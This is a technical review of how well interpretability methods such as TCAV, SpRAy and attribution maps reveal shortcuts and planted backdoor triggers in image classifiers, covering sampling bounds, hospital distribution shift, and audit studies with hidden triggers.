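TCAV and SpRAy can both be applied to images outside a network's training data. Kim and colleagues illustrate TCAV with labelled training photographs of zebras, but the calculation works on any photographs of zebras, and the concept pictures can also be new to the network. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on test images. A user could also take 200 new photographs. Both methods are limited by the set of examples the user has, wherever they come from.

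### What the results depend on

A TCAV score depends on the network only through its activations on the concept and random sets, which determine the CAV, and the gradients of the class logit on the class set, which determine the signs that TCAV counts. SpRAy depends on the network only through the attribution maps of the class set. Two networks that agree on these quantities get the same TCAV scores and the same SpRAy clusters, however much they differ on other inputs.

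Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that any interpretability tool that analyses a dataset can describe a model's behaviour only on features the user can sample in advance. It therefore can't find a failure that no available example triggers. They add that a user who already has the dataset may learn as much or more by looking directly at how the network handles it.

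The horse pictures in PASCAL VOC show that people can have a set of examples for a long time without knowing what is in it. The dataset was a public benchmark, but according to Lapuschkin and colleagues, nobody noticed the source tags on the pictures for almost a decade. SpRAy helps people discover what is in a set, although it can't add anything to it.

Held-out examples can be similar to training examples. The source tag occurred in both the training and test images of PASCAL VOC, so the classifier that relied on it still did well on the test. This is also why SpRAy could find the tag using only test images. If the tag had appeared only in the training images, the maps of the test images would not have shown it.

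A collection can also lack unusual cases. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that a dataset may show ships on water many times but hardly ever in a dry dock. When they gave the Fisher vector classifier a picture of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane", while the neural network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for "boat". The maps of ordinary boats had suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on water, but they didn't show what it would predict without water.

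### The extra problem with training examples

Training adjusts a network to give good answers on particular photographs, so its behaviour on those photographs may not be typical. In the extreme case, a network memorises each training photograph by some accidental detail, such as a certain tree in the background. Its gradients near these photographs could then differ from its gradients near other zebra photographs, and it could have a TCAV score of 0.95 on the training set but almost any score on new photographs. Researchers distrust accuracy on training data for the same reason.

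The concept and random pictures can also have this problem. If the network trained on them, its activations may separate them more cleanly than new pictures of the same kind. Holding back some pictures when fitting the CAV doesn't help if the network trained on all of them.

Training examples are the best place to look for a shortcut, because the network must have learned it from them. An analyst could therefore run SpRAy on the training images to find suspicious features, then use new images to estimate how often those features affect the network's predictions in practice.

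### What 200 fresh photographs support

Suppose a user has a trained network and a CAV for stripes, and now collects 200 new zebra photographs. Let $p$ be the share of all zebra photographs in the deployment distribution for which a small step along the CAV raises the zebra logit. This is the true TCAV score for that CAV, and the user wants to estimate it. The score measured on $n$ photographs, $\hat p$, is an average of zeros and ones, so Hoeffding's inequality applies:

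$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\epsilon=\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, which is about 0.096 for $n=200$. If the measured score is 0.80, the user can be 95% confident that the true score lies between about 0.70 and 0.90.

This conclusion needs three assumptions:

1. The user fixed the network and the CAV before collecting the photographs.
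2. The photographs are independent of one another.
3. They come from the deployment distribution.

The first assumption fails if the user tries many concepts and reports the one with the highest score. The margin has to grow from 0.096 to about 0.13 to hold for 20 concepts at once. It stays at 0.096 if the user averages the scores of 500 CAVs, as Kim and colleagues do, and fixed all 500 beforehand. Each photograph then contributes the share of CAVs with a positive slope, which is still a number between 0 and 1.

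An average of the slopes themselves is harder to bound, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a known range for the values. A few very negative slopes missing from the sample could make the true average much lower than the sample average.

The margin also does not cover errors in the CAV. If the CAV represents savannah grass instead of stripes, 200 photographs will give a good estimate of the network's response to savannah grass.

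The meaning of $p$ also depends on how the user selects the zebra photographs. If a person labels them, $p$ applies to real zebras. If the user takes photographs that the network labels "zebra", $p$ applies only to those, and the analysis leaves out the zebras that the network failed to recognise, which may be the most interesting ones.

The same 200 photographs also give evidence about how common a strategy could be if it never appears among them. Suppose the network uses some strategy, such as relying on a watermark, on a share $q$ of the class. The probability that none of $n$ independent photographs triggers it is $(1-q)^n$. With $n=200$, this falls below 5% once $q$ exceeds about 1.5%. So if nobody finds the strategy in the sample, and the check would have recognised it, its rate is probably below 1.5%, which still allows up to about 15,000 cases in a million.

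| Fresh photographs | Margin for the TCAV score | Highest rate of an unseen strategy | Cases in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.096 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.03% | 300 |

*All figures are at 95% confidence.*

The condition that the check would have detected the strategy is hard to meet. If a person reading the maps notices only half of the cases, the limit for 200 photographs doubles to about 3%.

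SpRAy supports an even weaker conclusion about other inputs, because it looks for groups of maps. With 200 maps, the original rule links each map to about five others, so a strategy needs at least six maps to form a separate part of the graph. The model must use a strategy on about 5.2% of the class for the sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least six such maps. An analyst who sees no suspicious cluster can therefore rule out only strategies more common than this, even if SpRAy never misses a group of six.

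### Changes of hospital, camera or user

A hospital that buys a classifier usually has different patients and equipment from the hospitals that supplied the examples. This breaks the third assumption, that the sample comes from the deployment distribution. The formula still gives a margin of 0.096, but that margin applies to the hospitals that supplied the examples.

Suppose the score is exactly 0.9 at the old hospitals, and 30% of future images will come from a new one. The new hospital's score could be anything between 0 and 1, so the overall score could range from $0.7\times0.9=0.63$ to $0.63+0.3=0.93$. Collecting another 10,000 images at the old hospitals would not narrow this range.

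Medical images often violate the second assumption too. If 200 images come from 20 patients, and the ten images of each patient always give the same result, the sample contains only 20 independent results and the margin is about 0.30.

Good evidence from pathology shows that such changes matter. Much of it concerns foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tissue images so that others can adapt them to specific tasks. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining procedures, scanner hardware, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols as things that can differ between medical centres, and none of these is a property of the disease.

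Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve of these models while deliberately making the test images less similar to the training images. Accuracy fell and the results became more variable. The foundation models still performed better than older convolutional networks, but the largest were not clearly more robust than the mid-sized ones.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a paper on prostate cancer, describes two earlier evaluations. De Jong and colleagues examined ten foundation models and found that, for all but one, they could predict an image's medical centre with 93–99% accuracy. They traced the classification errors to misleading similarities between images from the same centre. Kömen and colleagues later examined 20 models and found that none was fully robust. Performance still dropped from one centre to another after they tried to remove the differences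 between centres from both the images and the models' features.

None of these researchers measured TCAV scores or ran SpRAy, so we don't know how much the explanations would have changed. But a CAV is a direction among the same features that clearly reveal the medical centre, so TCAV scores would probably change at least a little from one centre to another.

The straightforward solution is to collect 200 new images at the new hospital and repeat the analysis there. This restores the margin of 0.096, but that margin may no longer hold if the hospital replaces its scanner.

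### A unit that no example activates

Sampling has a more basic limit. Adding one unit that stays inactive on every example changes the network without affecting any of the explanations.

Let $A$ contain all the class, concept and random examples, and let $g(x)$ be the activation of some layer for the input $x$. Add the unit

$$u(x)=\max\big(0,\;w\cdot g(x)+b\big).$$

This is a ReLU unit, the most common kind, which outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. We then add a multiple of its output to the zebra logit, so that $h(x)$ becomes $h(x)+c\,u(x)$. We choose $w$ and $b$ so that $w\cdot g(x)+b$ is negative for every example in $A$. This is always possible because $A$ is finite, so for any $w$ we can make $b$ negative enough.

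For example, suppose the layer has two numbers, stripe strength $a_1$ and brightness $a_2$. The original zebra logit is $a_1$. In every example, $a_1+a_2$ is less than 8. The new unit is $u=\max(0,\,a_1+a_2-8)$, and the new logit is $a_1-3u$. The CAV for stripes points along $a_1$.

| Picture | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $u$ | Original logit | New logit | Original slope | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
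| A typical example | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A zebra in bright snow | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Both networks have a TCAV score of 1.0 on the class set. On zebras in bright snow, the original network still scores 1.0, but the new one scores 0 because stripes lower its output for "zebra" in these pictures. The analysis of the class set would not reveal this.

The outputs on the examples stay the same because the unit adds $c\times0$ to the logit. The gradients with respect to the earlier layers also stay the same, because a ReLU unit has a slope of zero wherever its input is negative, and small changes in those layers don't activate it.

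But if the user computes the CAV in the layer that contains the new unit, the activation has one extra entry, with a nonzero gradient $c$. The conceptual sensitivity would then change by $c$ times the CAV's weight on that entry. This weight is zero if the linear classifier is regularised, meaning that it penalises large weights. The new entry is zero for every concept and random picture, so a weight on it can't help to separate them and would only increase the penalty. Without regularisation, the classifier might keep its initial weight on the entry. For a CAV based on the difference between averages, the weight is zero because the new entry is zero in both averages.

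The relevance maps also stay the same. An inactive unit contributes nothing to the logit, so LRP gives it no relevance to pass on to the pixels. The only exception is the flat rule, which would give the unit a share, so this argument holds only if the unit's layer uses a different rule. Because the maps are identical, SpRAy produces identical clusters.

The argument also applies to integrated conceptual sensitivity, the version of TCAV that follows a path from a baseline and so depends on more than the examples themselves. If the unit takes its input from the layer in which the path runs, that input changes linearly along the path. An input that is negative at both ends is therefore negative all the way along, so the argument only requires adding the baseline to the set $A$.

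The argument also assumes that real inputs can activate the unit, since otherwise the unit would have no practical effect. This is easy to arrange in a large layer. The activations of 300 examples, together with all their weighted averages, lie in a flat subspace of at most 299 dimensions. If the layer outputs 2,048 numbers, the activations of almost any new photograph should fall outside this subspace, and a single unit can then separate them from those of all the examples.

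### What more sampling would and would not detect

For any finite set of examples, one can construct a unit that is inactive on all of them but active on other inputs, although a larger set makes this harder. This is less of a problem in practice because the network normally exists before the user collects the sample. If the network already contains a unit that is active on 5% of the deployment distribution, 200 new inputs drawn from that distribution will almost certainly include one that activates it.

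Such an input can be among the examples and still go unnoticed. A unit that is active on one photograph out of 200 can change the TCAV score by at most 0.005, and it gives SpRAy a single unusual relevance map. Someone would have to look at the individual results to find it.

If the unit responds only to inputs that the sampled distribution never produces, such as images from a new type of scanner, no sample will activate it, so a million images from the old scanner would be no better than 200. Attackers are a similar problem because they choose their inputs. A trigger that occurs once in ten million ordinary pictures is usually harmless, but an attacker who knows about it can put it in every picture they submit.

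### Whether real networks differ like this

The inactive unit proves that the explanations don't determine what a network does on other inputs. It doesn't show whether ordinary training produces networks with dangerous hidden units by accident. People can plant such behaviour deliberately, and researchers do so to test explanation methods.

Training does little to stop a unit that is inactive on all the training examples from responding to other inputs. Those examples provide no information for adjusting the unit's weights, so training changes them only through any penalty on their size. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states the general principle that minimising errors on one kind of data doesn't determine performance on another.

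D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that this has practical consequences. They trained models with the same data and method, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights. The models performed equally well on held-out data. The researchers then gave them stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular kind of behaviour. Some tests used images altered by noise, for example, and others compared different groups of patients.

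Results on these stress tests varied from model to model. If the tests had simply been harder, all the models should have done worse by about the same amount. D'Amour and colleagues found this variation in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They describe a good result on held-out data as a contract that covers only future data from the same distribution.

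They distinguish this from the more familiar case of a shortcut that is useful throughout the training data. One of their examples is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helps any model trained on such pictures classify them accurately, and an analyst has a fair chance of discovering the shortcut because the ink is visible in the examples. When the data don't favour one strategy over another, the strategy a network learns may depend on the random seed, and the examples may not show which one it learned.

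This is the best evidence that the inactive unit matters in practice, although it doesn't quite show that explanations miss these differences, because D'Amour and colleagues compared the models by their predictions. Two models with equal accuracy may well have different TCAV scores or clusters, as the two horse classifiers did, and an analyst could then tell them apart without a stress test.

### Can a summary of single predictions be global?

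Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, object that TCAV and similar methods analyse each prediction separately and then summarise the results. The researchers find it "doubtful" that this explains the model "globally".

They give two reasons. First, a gradient treats the network as linear, which is accurate only close to each example or in the last, linear layer. Second, analysing predictions one at a time ignores the connections between examples of the same class, so it may miss what the network has learned about the class in general.

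The objection to gradients is sound because gradient saturation can hide a concept that the logit depends on. Using the last layer makes the linear approximation exact, but the score for any one CAV is then either 0 or 1, which is little improvement. Methods such as LRP and integrated gradients don't rely on the slope at a single point, so the objection applies to gradients rather than to summaries.

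TCAV analyses each example separately, so its score doesn't reflect relations between examples. This is much less true of SpRAy, which compares each example's relevance map with the others. That comparison allowed SpRAy to show that the classifier relied on a source tag in two groups of horse pictures.

Wu and colleagues propose to learn a single disturbance that changes the network's prediction for a whole class. This combines examples differently from TCAV, but they still come from a finite set, in this case the ImageNet training images. Wu and colleagues also accept that a global explanation should describe what is often important to a class and may give less weight to unusual cases. For example, they say leaves can matter for "tree" even though some trees have none. So they disagree with TCAV about how to summarise a set of examples, not about whether a set of examples is enough.

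A defender of TCAV could reply that every empirical test has this limitation. For example, researchers measure a classifier's accuracy on a sample of photographs and extrapolate to others, and few people conclude that accuracy is meaningless.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) gives this reply a formal basis. It defines a statistic of a function as anything that takes the function, possibly with a distribution and a data point, and returns a list of numbers. Its examples include the error rate on new data, measures of fairness, gradients and LRP. A TCAV score with a fixed CAV also fits the definition. Like accuracy, it is the average of a yes-or-no quantity over a distribution, so the margin of 0.096 holds for both.

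The reply succeeds against anyone who rejects TCAV merely because it uses a sample. It is a weaker defence of what people hope to learn from TCAV, partly because a TCAV score often lacks the clear meaning that accuracy has. Bordt and colleagues say a statistic has an interpretation if it corresponds clearly to some question people have. A low error rate, for example, means the network will probably label the next photograph correctly. They argue that many explanation methods have no such interpretation. Different ways of scoring the importance of features give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. A larger sample makes a TCAV score more precise, but it doesn't clarify what a score of 0.9 implies about the next patient.

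Casper and colleagues point out that much of the special value people see in interpretability tools is the prospect of learning how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues criticise testing because test sets are often small and unrepresentative, and because trying every variation of the input would take far too much data, but they ran SpRAy on a test set themselves. If explanations extrapolate no better than accuracy does, a hospital worried about its new scanner has little reason to prefer them to accuracy, which it could measure on images from that scanner. Bordt and colleagues recommend this kind of direct measurement whenever a suitable one exists.

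Explanations can still suggest what to test next, which accuracy can't. An average precision of about 80% on horses didn't indicate that a source tag mattered. Attribution maps of single pictures suggested that it did, so the researchers put the tag on a picture of a sports car, a combination that nobody would expect to find in the collection. Similarly, a SpRAy cluster led them to change the padding around the aeroplanes. In both cases, they learned how the classifiers behaved outside their usual examples from the edited pictures, not from the maps or the cluster.

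## Tests with hidden shortcuts and planted triggers

If SpRAy reveals nothing suspicious in a network, the network may have no shortcut, or the method may have missed one. A suspicious result can also be wrong, because a feature that stands out in the attribution maps may hardly affect the output. Researchers can tell these cases apart by planting a fault in the network themselves. They can then count how often a method finds the fault and, using a second network without it, how often the method raises a false alarm.

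A network may not learn to use a misleading feature that has been added to its training data. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, distinguishes the misleading correlations in a dataset from those a trained model uses. A tester therefore has to change the inputs and check that the output changes.

An explanation method could help a user with three different tasks:

1. Confirming a suspected fault. The user already wonders whether the network relies on a hospital tag.
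2. Noticing an unsuspected fault that the examples show. Some of the user's pictures contain the tag, but nobody has thought about it.
3. Finding a fault that the examples do not show. None of the user's pictures contains the tag.

A method that is good at confirming suspected faults may be useless for finding ones nobody suspected. SpRAy did find an unsuspected shortcut, the padding around the aeroplanes, but we can't tell from one success how often it fails.

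### X-rays with a hospital tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. The researchers wanted to find out whether explanations would reveal this to her.

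Their data were semi-synthetic, meaning real pictures with an artificial feature added. They used X-rays of hands, which a network sorts into five stages of development; X-rays of knees, which it grades for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The labels stayed correct, so a network could use the tag as a shortcut to the right class.

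They then measured how strongly each network relied on the added feature. Let $j$ be the class with the feature, $x$ a picture without it, $x^{+}$ the same picture with it, and $f(x)$ the label that the network gives. The spurious score is

$$\mathbb{P}\big[f(x^{+})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big].$$

If a network labels 100 untagged X-rays as something other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 90 of those labels to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three features.

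The study tested three families of explanation: attribution maps, TCAV, and training-point ranking, which estimates how much each training picture influenced a given prediction. The four attribution methods were the plain pixel gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of a picture; integrated gradients; and guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network.

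Three measures correspond to three things that can go right or wrong:

- The known-signal measure (K-SSD) takes a reliant network and a picture with the feature, and compares the explanation with the correct one, which marks only the feature. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the explanations of a reliant and a clean network on pictures without the feature. A high value means that a user with only such pictures gets no warning.
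- The false-alarm measure (FAM) compares the two networks' explanations on pictures with the feature. A high value means that the clean network looks as if it were reliant.

For attribution maps, Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges across the four kinds of map for the hand X-rays:

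| Measure | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the correct explanation (K-SSD) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Similarity of the two networks' maps without the feature (CCM) | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Similarity of the two networks' maps with the feature (FAM) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps marked the tag reasonably well when it was in the picture, and the results for stripes were similar, but they largely failed to mark the blur. Even a map that highlighted the whole background would not have shown that the blur mattered rather than something in the background. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) mentions another fault that attribution methods can miss, sensitivity to geometric transformations.

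The maps also raise false alarms, which are at least as troubling. Adebayo and colleagues compared the clean networks' maps of tagged pictures with a map that marks only the tag. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.46–0.61, not far below the 0.65–0.81 for the reliant networks. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 with the clean networks and 0.71 with the reliant ones, so its maps matched the tag slightly better when the network didn't rely on it. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't prove that the network uses it.

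Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that users can't detect the shortcut from maps of untagged pictures. The CCM figures only weakly support this. For three of the four methods they were between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the maps of the two networks did differ. But the engineer in their example has only one network, so she can't make this comparison. Even if she could, a difference between maps of untagged X-rays would not necessarily suggest a tag to her.

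SpRAy clusters maps like these, so it could repeat their false alarms, though the experiment did not include it. Suppose half of the pictures in a class carry a tag that a clean network does not use. If the maps highlight the tag anyway, SpRAy may put the tagged pictures in their own cluster, and the analyst would suspect a shortcut that doesn't exist. Editing the tag out of some pictures would show whether the network's predictions depend on it.

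### Why TCAV has to be given the concept

For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV with six medical concepts, all parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect to judge bone age, and with the three added features as further concepts. They trained 100 linear classifiers per concept and used a statistical test to compare the scores of the reliant and clean networks.

TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed reliance on the blur even when they tested for it. It gave fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, because it did not indicate that the clean networks relied on the added features. When the researchers compared only the medical concepts, they found no significant difference between reliant and clean networks. The scores may still have differed, but a radiologist who tested only medical concepts would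 have had no reason to suspect the tag.

This result occurs because TCAV scores each concept separately. Suppose a layer has two numbers, $a_1$ for the appearance of the wrist and $a_2$ for the tag. The logit is $a_1$ in a clean network and $a_1+5a_2$ in one that relies on the tag. The CAV for the wrist is $(1,0)$, and the slope along it is 1 in both networks, so "wrist" gets a TCAV score of 1 in both. The CAV for the tag is $(0,1)$, and the slope along it is 0 in the clean network and 5 in the other. This CAV reveals the fault, but the user will only compute it after thinking of the tag and collecting pictures of it. In a real network the directions overlap, so the score for "wrist" might change a little, but the user could not tell from the change that a tag had caused it.

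The class set, however, need not contain the tag. In this example, the slope along the tag's CAV is also 5 on untagged X-rays. If someone names the concept and supplies pictures of it, TCAV can confirm a fault that no picture in the class set shows. TCAV fails if the network responds to the concept only when the concept is strong, as with the inactive unit that no example activates.

A method called ACE generates the list of concepts automatically. It cuts pictures into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts for TCAV, so it can't produce a concept that its segmentation doesn't isolate. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the segmentation step would isolate the features they had added. It picked out the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

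Training-point ranking had a similar limitation. Given a tagged test picture, it ranked more tagged training pictures near the top for a network that relied on the tags than for a clean one. To discover the reliance, a user would have to choose a tagged picture and then notice the tags in the results. A common quality measure for these rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures from the same class as the test picture. This share was higher for the reliant networks, so it could give a user false confidence.

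### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

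| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the networks that relied on a hidden shortcut. This is good evidence that TCAV helps people confirm a fault they already suspect. Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject these networks.

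The explanations may still have had some effect on people who received no warning. Those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV gave clean networks a median rating of 4 and reliant ones a 3, while those shown no explanations gave both a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that is neutral about a network might well use it.

### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different test. They trained a classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a reliant or a clean network. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from new networks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

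The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from reliant networks and half from clean ones, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

$$1-D_{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups of explanations. It is 0 if the groups have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers fell too far short of this limit for the loss to be a good estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy. Unlike the measures of Adebayo and colleagues, accuracy has the same meaning for maps, training pictures and concepts.

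The experiments used dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise added to one class. For each of these features, there were 100 networks that relied on it and 100 clean networks. A classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on the remaining 30 of each.

| Explanation | dSprites: square, stripe, noise | 3dshapes: square, stripe, noise |
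|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps (integrated gradients) | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5. The classifier recognised reliant networks with at least 98% accuracy using only attribution maps of 3dshapes pictures that lacked the added feature and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that would help a person do the same.

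The two studies are compatible because the readers of the explanations were so different. The classifier was trained on 140 labelled networks, and all the reliant ones had the same added feature as the networks in the test. An engineer who has a single network and doesn't know what to look for can't train such a classifier, because she would already have to know the fault to produce 70 networks with it. Cardozo and colleagues show that the explanations contain information about the fault, but not that a user can extract it. It would be more relevant to train the classifier on several kinds of fault and test it on another kind.

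An accuracy of 80% is also less useful when faults are rare. Suppose one network in 20 relies on a shortcut, and the classifier is right 80% of the time both for these networks and for clean ones. Out of 1,000 networks, it correctly flags 40 of the 50 that rely on a shortcut and wrongly flags 190 of the 950 clean ones, so only about one in six flagged networks has the fault.

Cardozo and colleagues do expose a weakness in the earlier measurements. When they replaced the attribution maps with pure noise, the K-SSD measure was still 0.965, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps. Their classifier scored 0.51 on the same noise, correctly indicating that the noise contained no information. This is a reason for caution about the exact similarity values that Adebayo and colleagues report for maps. It doesn't affect their user study or TCAV results, which don't use that similarity index.

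The low scores for extracted concepts are also not evidence against TCAV. Cardozo and colleagues tested Concept Model Extraction, which uses a network's activations to predict which concepts a picture contains. TCAV measures how the logit responds to a concept, so the two methods could perform quite differently.

### Twelve planted triggers

A hospital tag predicts the right label during training. A planted trigger is a feature that the testers deliberately tie to a wrong one. Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers of three types in a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet:

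| Type | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | A smiley makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | A texture like elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Ordinary object in the scene | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles worked on any picture, and the other half worked only on pictures of one class. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by just 2.9 percentage points.

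Casper and colleagues first gave 16 attribution methods an easy task. Each method received pictures that already contained a patch, and the researchers measured how well its map matched the patch's position. They compared the methods with a simple edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the network's output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods were slightly better than it on average, but LRP, which Lapuschkin and colleagues use for SpRAy, was not among them.

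This is a poor result for tools applied to images that contained the trigger. It is consistent with the false alarms in the X-ray experiment, since a method that responds to edges will highlight a tag whether or not the network uses it. But it doesn't settle how SpRAy would perform. LRP has several variants, and Casper and colleagues used the one in the Captum library. They also scored each map pixel by pixel, whereas SpRAy compares coarse versions of many maps. They did not test occlusion on styles or objects, and they note that it has known difficulties with very small features, large features and sets of features.

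The hardest of the three tasks was finding a trigger without any example of it. Input synthesis starts from the network instead of a dataset. The user chooses a class, and an algorithm adjusts an image until the network gives that class a high score. If a fork in an image makes the network predict "cicada", an image synthesized for that class may contain something like a fork.

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones. Four of the seven were versions of feature visualisation, which produces an image that strongly activates a chosen unit of the network. The most successful of the seven, robust feature-level adversaries, adjusts the internal numbers of an image generator, so the results look more like real objects. One of the new methods trains such a generator to produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches a large collection of real pictures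 for the ones the network processes most like the synthetic patches.

To measure how useful the images were, the researchers recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose one of eight possible answers, so guessing was right 12.5% of the time. No method helped people identify the triggers more than half the time. The combination of all nine did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. No method worked for the styles. Images made for the class itself were more helpful than images made for individual units inside the network.

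Several methods did far better than guessing, even without any picture of the trigger. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution tools. That seems a fair description of what each tool needs, but they scored attribution maps by correlation and synthetic images by people's answers, so the tools' performance can't be compared directly. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier than a real audit, because an auditor has no list of eight candidates guaranteed to contain the fault.

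### The four secret triggers

The same network contained four more triggers that the researchers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to identify them by any means. In another part of the contest, entrants tried to beat the best earlier result on the original 12 triggers, which was 49% correct answers. Yun and others set a new record with an improved version of the generator method.

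The secret triggers were all ordinary objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. They worked on only 18–40% of pictures. The five entries had very different results:

| Entry | Approach | Secret triggers identified |
|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | Directions computed from the names of concepts | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Improved image generator | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Images optimised for the class | 3 of 4 |
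| FEUD | Synthetic image, then a text description and a clearer image | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Search through real pictures | 1 of 4 |

TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, builds on TCAV and partly removes the need for the user to suspect the right concept. It uses CLIP, a model that represents text and pictures in a common space. A linear layer converts CLIP's representation of a word such as "spoon" into a direction in the tested network's activations. Like TCAV, the method then measures the slope of the class logit along this direction. Because it doesn't need pictures of each concept, it can test a very long list of concepts with little effort.

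Nicolson built the list of concepts by asking a language model for words related to each ImageNet class. Many of these words naturally have steep slopes, since a network should respond to "grass" when it classifies lawn mowers. He therefore ran the same test on an ImageNet network without the triggers and ranked the concepts by the difference between the two networks. The highest-ranked concepts for each class were likely to be related to the trigger.

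A method based on concept directions can therefore propose a fault if it has a list that includes the right concept and a clean network for comparison. The list is now easy to get for everyday objects, though it may be harder for a scanner artefact with no common name. The clean network is a bigger obstacle. The contest used a network whose untampered relatives are freely available, but a hospital that trains a network on its own X-rays has no version it knows to be free of shortcuts. A second network trained on the same X-rays would probably learn the same shortcut, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

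According to the competition report, each patch and object trigger can now be revealed by at least one method, but no method can yet reveal the style triggers. As with the blurred background, a feature that changes the look of the picture is much harder to show to a person than an object is.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults are usually strong. In the X-ray experiment, a network counted as reliant on the added feature only if that feature changed more than 85% of the eligible predictions. Most of the patch and style triggers worked more than 90% of the time. Natural shortcuts, such as the padding around the aeroplanes, can be much weaker. Casper and colleagues say planted triggers may therefore be much easier to find than real faults.

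In another respect, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. The researchers paired triggers and classes at random, so nobody would expect a fork to make a model predict "cicada". Natural shortcuts often make some sense after the fact, since horses appear near hurdles and boats on water. A specialist who knows how a hospital takes its X-rays might guess several likely shortcuts before running any explanation method, and could then use TCAV to test them.

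A method that misses a strong planted fault is unlikely to find a weaker natural fault of the same kind. For example, if attribution maps can't show a blur that controls nearly every prediction, they are unlikely to show one that controls only a few. Success is weaker evidence, because the method may have found the planted fault only because it was strong. Casper and colleagues used only 12 triggers and one form of survey, and they don't think a poor result proves a tool worthless.

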